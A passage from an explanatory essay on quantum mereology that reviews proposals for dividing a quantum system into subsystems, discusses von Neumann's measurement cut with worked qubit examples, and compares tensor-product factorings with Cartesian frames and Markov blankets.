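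Loizeau and Sels (2024), in *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum*, instead look for the division whose parts interact most weakly. If two parts don't interact, each energy of the whole is the sum of one energy from each part, so a program can search for two lists of energies whose sums come close to the energies of the whole. The method needs no initial state and can handle about 20 spins, which have about a million basic states, whereas Carroll and Singh's calculations were limited to about 30 states. But the division with the weakest interaction needn't give the most classical parts, and Loizeau and Sels leave open to what extent their solution is unique.

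Nearly classical behaviour may not single out one factoring either. Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) show in *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds* that every Hamiltonian has a factoring with pointer states that never become entangled. These states also never change, so this kind of classical world is very limited. But Adil and colleagues also found Hamiltonians with several different factorings that have pointer states. In one model, a central spin interacts with the spins around it, but a different factoring divides the same whole into two parts that don't interact.

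The chosen factoring can also be unstable. *Mereological Quantum Phase Transitions* (2025) selects the parts that mix information most slowly, and finds that at certain points a small change in the Hamiltonian leads to a very different division.

### Can the Hamiltonian and the state be enough?

Soulas and colleagues discuss a theorem by Cotler and others about Hamiltonians in which only a few parts interact at a time. For almost all such Hamiltonians, only one factoring gives parts that interact this way, up to a certain equivalence. The theorem assumes that the factoring is unique in this sense for at least one Hamiltonian, an assumption Cotler and colleagues supported with simulations of small systems.

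The physicist Cristi Stoica objected that the factoring is never strictly unique. Letting a factoring change over time according to the Hamiltonian usually produces a different factoring in which the Hamiltonian has exactly the same form. Soulas and colleagues reply that strict uniqueness is too strong a requirement. Rotating the Hamiltonian, the state and the factoring together leaves every prediction unchanged, so a factoring needs to be unique only up to such rotations. They prove that a Hamiltonian and a state can determine a factoring in this sense, if enough of the relations between them are also specified.

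Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replies that these relations include how entangled the state is, which changes over time. One must therefore either prescribe how the relations change, fix them at one special moment, or deny that entanglement can change. Stoica compares the method to entering the electron's mass by hand and then claiming to have derived it.

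Soulas and colleagues are right about the kind of uniqueness that matters for predictions. But Stoica's objection to their construction is also good, because the relations they specify are an additional input. The construction shows how to describe a factoring precisely, but not why that factoring is the right one.

### Fields's argument against interacting parts

Fields (2018), in *Consistent quantum mechanics admits no mereotopology*, argues that a Hilbert space can be consistently divided only into parts that don't interact. The argument uses the theory of consistent histories, which assigns probabilities to sequences of events only if the alternatives don't interfere with one another. It has four main steps:

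1. Whether something belongs to the system or to the environment is a piece of classical information.
2. In quantum theory, one can get such information only by measurement.
3. The measurements that sort things into system and environment form a consistent history only if the two sides are unentangled.
4. Interactions entangle the two sides, so the sides must not interact.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that we have to discover the boundary by measurement. Physicists normally specify the factoring as part of the model, and the Hamiltonian can then include an interaction between the factors. Measurements on separate factors commute even if the state is entangled. Some interactions leave certain states unentangled, as the formula for pointer states shows.

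The argument is more persuasive against Fields's real target, the view that systems are basic entities in quantum theory. Many physicists explain the separateness of everyday objects by decoherence, in which contact with the environment suppresses interference. But decoherence works by entangling each object with its environment, so it can't also explain how the object is separate from that environment.

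### Von Neumann's cut

In 1932, the mathematician John von Neumann examined the choice of a different boundary, the one between the system being measured and whatever measures it. Textbook quantum theory has one rule for each side. The measured system changes smoothly according to its Hamiltonian until a measurement takes place. The measurement gives a definite result, with the probabilities described above, and changes the system's state to match.

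Von Neumann argued that this cut can be moved. When someone reads a thermometer, one can treat the thermometer as the measuring device, or include it in the measured system and treat the observer's eye as the measuring device. One can even include the eye in the system and leave only part of the brain on the other side of the cut.

Suppose a qubit is in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. If the cut lies between the qubit and the device, the result is 0 with probability |a|². To include the device in the measured system, we can model it as a second qubit that starts in |0⟩ and copies the first through a controlled-NOT operation. This time the operation is a physical process, not a relabelling. The state becomes

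a|00⟩ + b|11⟩,

and someone who looks at the device finds 0 with probability |a|², as before.

This agreement depends on two conditions. First, the description of the measurement must include the device's errors. If the device copies the bit correctly only 90 per cent of the time, it shows 0 with probability 0.9|a|² + 0.1|b|², wherever the cut lies. Anyone who puts the device on the measuring side and treats it as perfect will get |a|² instead.

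The other condition is that no later measurement detects interference between the possible records. Suppose a and b are both 1/√2, and someone measures X⊗X on the qubit and the device. If the cut lies beyond the device, the state is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. X⊗X flips both bits, which leaves this state unchanged, so the expected value is 1. If the cut lies between the qubit and the device, the first measurement has already left them in either |00⟩ or |11⟩. X⊗X turns each of these into the other, so the expected value is 0.

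In practice, the environment usually hides this difference. If a passing air molecule picks up a third copy of the bit, the state is (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, and X⊗X on the first two copies has an expected value of 0 wherever the cut lies. Only a measurement that included the molecule could reveal the difference. A real thermometer leaves traces in far too many particles for anyone to carry out such a measurement.

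Moving von Neumann's cut regroups the qubit, the device and the observer without changing the factors, much as one might count the greenhouse's heater as part of the agent or part of the environment. But the controlled-NOT factoring creates new factors, as dividing the greenhouse into weather and comfort does.

### How far the comparison goes

A tensor product is the closest quantum counterpart to the factorisation S = A × E behind the simplest Cartesian frames. In both, changing the division leaves predictions for a fixed quantity unchanged, as with the greenhouse's measured records. But other properties, such as entanglement, depend on the factorisation, much as leakage depends on the boundary. The proposed criteria for choosing a division are also similar: what someone can control, how weakly the parts interact, and how simply they behave.

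If S = A × E, every state in S is a pair made up of a state of A and a state of E. Most pure states of two quantum systems can't be written as such a pair, because the systems are entangled. Describing a pure state of two qubits takes six real numbers, for example, but an unentangled one takes only four. A matrix with the first qubit's states as rows and the second's as columns would therefore leave out every entangled state.

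Each row of a Cartesian frame is an option the agent can choose, whereas a tensor factor contains only possible states. The approach of Zanardi and colleagues is closer to a frame, because it starts from what an experimenter can do. *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) also connects the division into subsystems with the definition of agents, and tries to recover the order of cause and effect from the same mathematical structure.

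A Markov blanket requires a joint probability distribution over all the variables, but quantum theory gives none for the results of measuring X and Z on the same qubit, because one can't measure both at once. Entropy also differs. Two classical bits together have at least as much entropy as either one alone, because someone who knows both values knows each. In the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, the entropy of the whole is zero, but each qubit has an entropy of one bit. By the usual formula, the entropy of one qubit given the other is 0 − 1 = −1 bit, which is impossible for classical bits. Physicists do have a quantum version of conditional mutual information, but they can't generally interpret it as the dependence that remains once someone knows the boundary's value, because a quantum boundary needn't have a definite value.
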